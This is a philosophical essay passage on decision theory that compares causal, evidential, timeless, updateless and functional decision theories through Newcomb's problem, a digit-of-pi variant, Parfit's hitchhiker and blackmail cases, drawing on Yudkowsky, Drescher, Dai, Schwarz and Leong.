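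An arrow between two mathematical facts can't mean that one implies the other. Given the axioms of arithmetic, any two theorems imply each other, so every pair would have arrows in both directions. A commenter on *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* objected that the resulting graph would be full of cycles, and infinite for most interesting theories. The products above and their sum already form a cycle, because whether any one of the three is odd follows from whether the other two are. Each fact is then both upstream and downstream of the others, so the agent cannot change one and recompute only the facts downstream of it.

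The arrows could follow the order of calculation, but arithmetic doesn't favour one calculation over another. If we get 41 by adding 21 and 20, the sum depends on the products. But someone could also find 41 by listing primes, since it is the thirteenth, and then subtract 3 × 7 to get 20. Her arrows run from 41 and 21 to 20, so if 3 × 7 were 22, she would get 19. The predictor in the pi case does calculate in a definite order. It runs the simulation, checks the digit and then fills the box. Yudkowsky's preferred repair uses that order and gives the answer Drescher wanted, but the order comes from what the predictor's computer does, not from the mathematics.

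Drescher himself suggested that Pearl's methods might extract a graph without cycles from the agent's probabilities. Roughly, one draws arrows from two facts to a third if the two are independent until one learns the third, as separate causes of one effect usually are. Suppose an agent in the pi case gives D a probability of 0.5 and E a probability of 0.1, and treats them as independent. They become dependent once she learns whether the box is full, so arrows could run from D and E to the box being full, as Drescher would want.

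Her probabilities fit a second graph just as well, in which arrows run from the box and the digit to D. The box has a probability of one half of being full whether or not the digit is zero, so the box and the digit are also independent, and they become linked once she learns D. If she cuts D off from its causes in this graph, changing D changes neither the box nor the digit, so she takes both boxes. If she had instead given D a probability of 0.8, only the first graph would fit, because the box would be full with probability 0.8 if the digit is not zero and 0.2 if it is. Choosing the graph this way may be reasonable for describing her beliefs, but the order of dependence among mathematical facts should hardly change with how confident she is that she will take one box.

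Another commenter objected that even if she had the right graph, changing any node would be useless, because a false statement of arithmetic implies every other statement. Surgery avoids this by letting her draw conclusions only along the arrows. If she sets "3 × 7 is odd" to false, she can conclude that the sum is even, but she must disregard the list of primes, which shows that the sum is 41. She must also disregard the fact that 3 × 7 is one more than 4 × 5, or she will conclude that 4 × 5 is odd. A mathematical fact usually has many proofs, and she has to set aside every one that would restore what she changed or spread the change where she doesn't want it. Surgery doesn't identify those proofs, so whoever draws the graph has to do that first.

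She also has to decide how large a change to make. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* lists several ways to understand the supposition that 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336. If nothing else about arithmetic changes, subtracting the same numbers from both sides shows that no number equals itself. If addition changes only for that one pair, 1 + 6,288 + 1,047 can still be 7,336, but the answer depends on which numbers one adds first. Or the numeral "1048" might stand for a different number. That last change is possible, but it doesn't help an agent, because renaming a number does not affect what a predictor calculates.

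Schwarz raises the same question about FDT. Suppose FDT returns one act for the agent's current problem and another for a different problem. When she imagines a different output for her current problem, does the output for the other problem stay the same? If it changes too, FDT may recommend an act because of the benefits of choosing some other act in another situation. If it stays the same, she has to imagine a procedure that makes an exception for a single input, and a predictor who understands the procedure only in general terms might not notice the exception.

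Experiments can often show what would follow if a physical cause were different. A researcher can give a drug to half the patients in a trial and see what changes, but no experiment can make 3 × 7 even. Yudkowsky and Soares say Pearl gave a compelling account of how to discover causal structure from observation and experiment, and concede that no one has an equivalent for the other kinds of dependence that FDT needs.

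## What would justify one rule about what to hold fixed over another?

We can't test a rule about what to hold fixed by changing a digit of pi and observing the result. Proving that rational agents maximise expected utility doesn't help either, because CDT, EDT and FDT all accept that principle. As Barnett points out in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, they disagree about which facts an agent should hold fixed while she calculates. A natural suggestion is that she should use whichever rule serves her best.

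### Letting the agent pick the rule

Drescher developed this suggestion into metacircular decision theory in the discussion of *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. In this theory, an agent first asks which facts to leave out when inferring what each option would lead to, and picks the omission that would give the best outcome if she compared her options that way. She then asks the same question about that choice, and stops when asking it again changes nothing. Drescher meant this as a procedure for the agent to follow, not only as a test for other theories.

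A case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit shows how this might work. A driver finds a hitchhiker dying of thirst in the desert, and will take her to the city only if he expects her to pay him $100 on arrival. She cares only about herself and has no way to commit herself to paying. If she reaches the city and holds fixed that she is there, paying just costs her $100. If she does not hold it fixed, she can reason that the driver would have left her to die if she were not going to pay.

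So she asks which treatment of the fact leads to the better outcome. Her answer depends on how she treats the fact while comparing them. If she holds fixed that she is in the city, leaving the fact out looks like a way to lose $100. If she leaves the fact out of the comparison too, leaving it out looks like what saved her life. Either way, she favors the treatment she is already using, so repeating the question will not change her mind.

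Yudkowsky objects, in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, that the procedure always needs a starting theory to define "leads to the best outcome", and that different starting theories may lead to different final theories. Suppose an agent who uses CDT begins the procedure at 7 a.m. One predictor scanned her at 6 a.m., another will scan her at 8 a.m., and at noon she will face a Newcomb problem with each. According to CDT, adopting a rule of one-boxing would cause the second predictor to put $1 million in its box. The rule could not affect what the first predictor saw, so in that problem it would only cost her $1,000. She therefore adopts a rule of one-boxing if the scan came after 7 a.m. and two-boxing if it came before.

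The rule is stable, because when she reviews it at nine, she still finds that nothing she adopts could affect the six o'clock scan. By the same reasoning, she will defect against a psychological twin if they became alike before seven. An agent who started from EDT, and had not seen inside the boxes, would settle on one-boxing with both predictors, because adopting that rule would be good evidence that the first predictor had foreseen it. The CDT agent would also one-box with both if she had begun thinking at five, but it is hard to believe that the right choice at noon depends on when she began thinking about it.

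Yudkowsky allowed that a version of the procedure with only one stable result would be a good candidate for the correct theory. Failing that, he proposed starting from human common sense and asking whether any fact should be treated differently from how TDT or UDT treats it. If not, and if those theories also endorse themselves, the procedure leads humans to those theories. He admitted that neither theory was complete enough to pass this test. Another difficulty is that people have at least two different common-sense views of Newcomb's problem.

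Drescher conceded that his proposal was "hastily specified and too simpleminded to be correct". He still aimed to set out the different kinds of "if" side by side and find a criterion for choosing among them. He also thought people would need persuading that TDT was for the best even when a predictor had taken its snapshot before they were persuaded. No argument from the 7 a.m. agent's own starting point will persuade her of that.

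### Where the answer gets written in

Drescher had also wondered whether TDT assumes its conclusion. When a TDT agent performs surgery on her decision, she changes every other instance of the same computation to match, but whether she should do this was the point in dispute. Yudkowsky answered with the example of the two calculators, in which an agent needs a node for the unknown product just to bet sensibly on the displays. Similarly, an agent who knows her own code and the predictor's, but not yet her decision, needs a node for the output of her computation.

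This is a good argument because it doesn't rely on verdicts about Newcomb's problem. But it supports only including the extra node in the graph. A causal decision theorist can accept that node, use it for all her forecasts, and still intervene on her physical act when she compares options. *Decision theory* lists three nodes that an agent could set using Pearl's method. Which one she sets affects what she does in Newcomb's problem, and in a Prisoner's Dilemma against someone who runs the same algorithm but cannot examine her.

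| What the agent sets | Newcomb's problem | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Her physical act | Two-boxes | Defects |
| Her inner make-up | One-boxes | Defects |
| The output of her algorithm | One-boxes | Cooperates |

UDT in Dai's form has no graph, but in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, Drescher argued that the same assumption can enter when someone writes the world program. In the ordinary transparent-box problem, without the digit of pi, Dai's program, P, calls the agent's decision program, S, once for the prediction and once for the choice. So when the agent works out what would happen if S returned "both boxes", the prediction changes too.

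Drescher offered an alternative, P1, in which the line for the prediction calls a program S1, whose output is fixed, and only the line for the choice calls S. A second program, P2, is the same except that its prediction line calls S2, which gives the opposite output. Whether S1 or S2 matches S depends on what the agent actually does. Suppose that on seeing the million, S1 takes one box and S2 takes both. Suppose also that the agent always takes both boxes if the large one is empty.

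| What S does on seeing the million | Payoff in P | Payoff in P1 | Payoff in P2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If the agent takes one box, S matches S1, and both P and P1 correctly give her a million dollars. If she takes both, S matches S2, and both P and P2 correctly give her a thousand. In each case, the two programs give the same result for what she actually does, and they have the same causal structure. They differ only in the result they give for the option she rejects. With P she should take one box. With P1 and P2 she should take both, since that pays $1,000 more in one program and makes no difference in the other. Drescher agreed that P was the right program but wanted to know why.

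One commenter replied that the program is part of the problem's description, not its analysis, and that Dai had only translated the English faithfully. Drescher thought that more than one translation could be faithful. The commenter said that if so, either the translations give the same payoff for every possible input, and any sound theory will treat them alike, or the problem is underspecified. Drescher answered that the physical story was fully specified. It leaves out what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently, which a decision theory is supposed to work out.

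The last reply was that P1 describes a different problem. If S has to match S1, and S1 is already part of the world, then the agent has nothing to decide. If S may differ from S1, the predictor has simulated somebody else. This is a fair objection to P1 as a program, but it does not refute the two-boxer. She thinks that the predictor's run of her program ended yesterday and that only today's run is still up to her, a view that P1 expresses clumsily and P leaves out.

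Dai answered that a real agent would care about all possible world programs and use its memories and observations to tell which of them call it, rather than rely on a programmer's translation. In the puzzles, we assume that the predictor has already given the agent enough evidence about the structure of the problem. That explains how an agent could come to believe in P, but not how the evidence could favour P over P1, since the two agree about everything that anyone will ever observe.

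Philosophers face the same difficulty when they draw up a table of payoffs. In the definition that Barnett takes from Joyce, the columns are states of the world outside the agent's control, and the theories disagree about what she controls. In the usual table for Newcomb's problem, the columns are a full box and an empty box, and two-boxing is better in both. If the columns are instead "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", one-boxing pays $1,000,000 in the first and nothing in the second, two-boxing pays $1,000 and $1,001,000, and neither option is better in both. The two tables contain the same payoffs, and to choose between them the agent must already know whether to hold fixed the contents of the box or the accuracy of the prediction.

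In the pi case, Dai's program computes the digit on a line that never calls S, so the digit stays the same whatever the agent does. This is the right answer, but it depends on Dai having written the line that way. A good reason to write it that way is that the predictor's computer would check the digit without any input from the agent. This reason comes from how the problem came about, and it is better than any found in UDT itself.

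### Which agents do better

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT partly by arguing that its followers end up with more. Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that this depends on how one counts. Suppose 100 FDT agents and 100 CDT agents play the transparent-box game against a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time. The FDT agents take only the large box whatever they see in it, and the CDT agents always take both.

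| | Finds the large box full | Finds it empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDT agents | 99 agents, $1,000,000 each | 1 agent, nothing | $990,000 |
| CDT agents | 1 agent, $1,001,000 | 99 agents, $1,000 each | $11,000 |

The FDT agents do far better on average. But a CDT agent gets $1,000 more than an FDT agent who sees the same thing, whether the box is full or empty. CDT agents do worse overall only because they rarely find the million. Whether to count this against them depends on whether an agent should, when she chooses, treat what she sees as something that could have been otherwise. The same difficulty arose with the many imagined trials of the pi case.

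Schwarz accepts the averages, but in a later comment he suggests a different test, which compares the theories' results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them. CDT generally does better on that test. Schwarz says he cannot prove that his test is the better one, but one-boxers cannot prove that theirs is better either.

A predictor who dislikes FDT could also offer good options to CDT agents and only bad ones to FDT agents, who would then do worse whatever they chose. A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that this can hardly count against FDT, because no theory could protect its users from being punished for using it. Most people would agree, but causal decision theorists have long said much the same about Newcomb's problem, where they think the predictor rewards people for being irrational.

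To set such cases aside, Yudkowsky and Soares confine their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does, or would do, in the problem at hand. Schwarz asks what "depends" means here. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often come out ahead. If it means causal dependence, as in CDT, Newcomb's problem is itself unfair, because the outcome depends partly on the contents of a box, which the agent cannot affect. FDT does best across the fair problems only if "depends" is used in FDT's own sense.

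A commenter on *Decision theory* describes a clearly unfair predictor that looks only at a dot on each player's forehead. A red dot has always gone with a mental defect that makes people answer "one box" to every question, and everyone with a blue dot has so far taken both boxes. The predictor's record is perfect, yet someone with a blue dot would gain nothing by taking one box. The commenter suspects that two-boxers imagine Newcomb's predictor as something like this. One-boxers can reply that Newcomb's predictor responds to how the agent reasons about this choice, while the dot predictor does not. That difference is real, but a two-boxer will still say that both predictors reward something the player had before she chose.

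Some advocates of these theories want fairness for a more modest purpose. In the discussion of *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, one commenter explains that theorists impose such conditions so that they can prove something, not because real environments always meet them. Without the conditions, the best provable advice might be to always use CDT, in case someone switches off the simulation of anyone who doesn't. Imposing the conditions is a sensible way to do mathematics, but a proof that FDT does best under conditions chosen to make the proof possible gives a two-boxer no reason to change her mind.

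Schwarz also describes a case in which he thinks FDT does badly by any measure. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure having them would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends that he have them. He and everyone like him then lead worse lives than people who use CDT.

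A commenter argued that the story is incoherent if every generation is certain to face the same problem, because the line must have begun with someone who had no such reason to have children. Schwarz replied that he meant the correlation to be only probable, and that he could see no meaningful statistical sense in which the FDT agents do better. Under FDT, when the man in the story imagines choosing differently, he also imagines FDT making a different recommendation to everyone who has used it, including his father, whose life no disposition of his own could have influenced.

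### Acting well and being well made

Much of the argument about success conflates the question of which act is rational with the question of what kind of agent it is best to be or to build. These questions can have different answers. For example, if someone offers you a million dollars to take a pill that makes you believe that 2 + 2 = 5, you have an excellent reason to take the pill but no reason to think that 2 + 2 = 5.

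Schwarz separates the two questions with a case of blackmail. You have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, and you will never be in such a position again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. He agrees that it would have been better to be someone who refuses, but argues that not being blackmailed is no longer one of your options.

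An engineer designing an agent for a world full of blackmailers would want one that refuses to pay. According to Schwarz, the engineer could achieve this without FDT by changing what the agent cares about. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than pay, and blackmailers who can predict this will leave it alone. The same method works for two clones under arrest. If both stay silent, each serves one year, and if both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten. A clone who cares about the other's years in prison as much as her own will compare the totals. If the other stays silent, the total is two years if she stays silent too and ten if she confesses. If the other confesses, the total is ten whatever she does. So she can stay silent while following CDT.

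Schwarz would build this sort of agent for a world like ours, and accepts that it would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, which practically never arises. Barnett distinguishes choosing what to program into an AI from giving a theory of ideal rationality. A programmer may ignore a problem that the AI will never meet, but a theory of ideal rationality must give the right answer in Newcomb's problem however rare it is.

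Nearly everyone agrees that an agent who can commit herself to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. One-boxers often take this to show that one-boxing is rational. Schwarz replies that a real commitment turns her future self into an automaton that carries out a plan and no longer decides anything, and that the benefit of being an automaton doesn't show what she should do if she is free to choose when the time comes.

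Drescher, who one-boxes, largely agrees about this. He says that unless cultivating a disposition removes the later choice, the agent still needs a reason to act on it when she chooses, and nobody has explained why that reason should have anything to do with her having cultivated the disposition earlier. He was criticising disposition-based decision theory, a proposal by the philosopher Justin Fisher on which an agent should act on the disposition that it would have been best to have at a certain critical point. Drescher imagined a predictor that took its snapshot of the world before the agent was born. He argued that she can still expect to do better by one-boxing, even though she could not have had the right disposition when the snapshot was taken.

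Yudkowsky objected that picking the best disposition already requires a decision theory, and that if this theory is CDT, the agent will again two-box when the predictor's snapshot of her was taken early enough. One could also ask for the best disposition for choosing dispositions, and so on. Yudkowsky wanted a theory that gives good answers when the agent applies it directly to her choice, without first asking what kind of agent to be. TDT was meant to do this, but it does so by using a different kind of "if", which is what needed justifying.

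An agent that copies a well-made agent's choice may not get the same result. A commenter on *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* imagines a very intelligent person in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a machine that is known to cooperate with FDT agents. The person correctly works out that an FDT agent would cooperate here, and so cooperates. The machine foresees that the person would reach this conclusion even if the machine were going to defect, so it defects and the person gets nothing. FDT agents did well because their cooperation was tied to the machine's, and the person's cooperation was not.

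A causal decision theorist can coherently, if oddly, hold that two-boxing is rational, that it would be better to be someone who one-boxes, and that she would build one-boxers if asked. Her theory then implies that people should, in some circumstances, stop following it. A moral theory can have the same implication, as when a utilitarian concludes that people do more good if they don't calculate utilities. The two sides disagree about whether this is a serious fault in a theory of rational choice.

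### Asking what the counterfactual is for

In *Decisions*, Leong argues that the definition of a counterfactual depends on the question we are using it to answer, and thinks people go wrong by looking for the correct one before saying what they want it for. When a causal decision theorist imagines acting differently, she usually keeps the past as it was, even though a different choice would have required a different brain state and therefore a different past. The imagined world is inconsistent, but for nearly all decisions this does no harm, because nothing she cares about depends on the inconsistency. It does matter when a predictor has examined her brain.

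Leong therefore prefers to trace all the consequences of a different choice backwards as well as forwards. This gives one complete and consistent world for each option, and the agent should choose as though she stood outside them all and could pick the best. In Newcomb's problem, only the world where she takes one box has a million dollars in it. When the boxes are transparent and she sees the million, Leong treats its presence as a fact about the actual world only, so the money need not be there in the others.

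The approach is attractive in the pi case because it lets the agent reach Drescher's verdict without imagining a false statement of arithmetic. Her brain and the past that produced it could have been different, but no consistent world has different mathematics. Suppose that she takes one box and the digit is not zero. In the consistent world where she takes both, her brain is different, the predictor's simulation of her gives a different result, the digit is the same, and the large box is empty. If she doesn't know the digit, however, she cannot tell which of the worlds she can describe are consistent. She would have to weigh both possible digits, and she would still need a reason to give them the same weights for each option, since her choice is evidence about the digit.

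Leong does not consider the argument conclusive, but says that at worst it should lead to a productive mistake. One drawback is that worlds with different pasts may not be comparable. An agent in front of a full box and an agent in front of an empty one seem to face different problems, and the great merit of holding the past fixed was that every option started from the same place. Leong also accepts some circularity, because we can prefer one notion of a decision to another only if we already have some notion of deciding. Any justification therefore has to start from that rough notion and improve it.

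If that is right, much depends on which judgements we start from. Kment starts from the judgements that Newcomb cases support CDT and that Ahmed's bets support EDT, then looks for an account that gets them all right. But a one-boxer would start with different cases, and Elga's argument shows that the judgements on a list may be impossible to satisfy together. The pi case is a firmer starting point than most. Drescher, Yudkowsky and Dai had different theories, or parts of theories, and none of them could say in general what depends on a choice, but all three were sure that taking a second box would not change a digit of pi. Yudkowsky gave up the original definition of dependence because it implied otherwise. A causal decision theorist, who disagrees with them about almost everything else here, would agree with them about pi.
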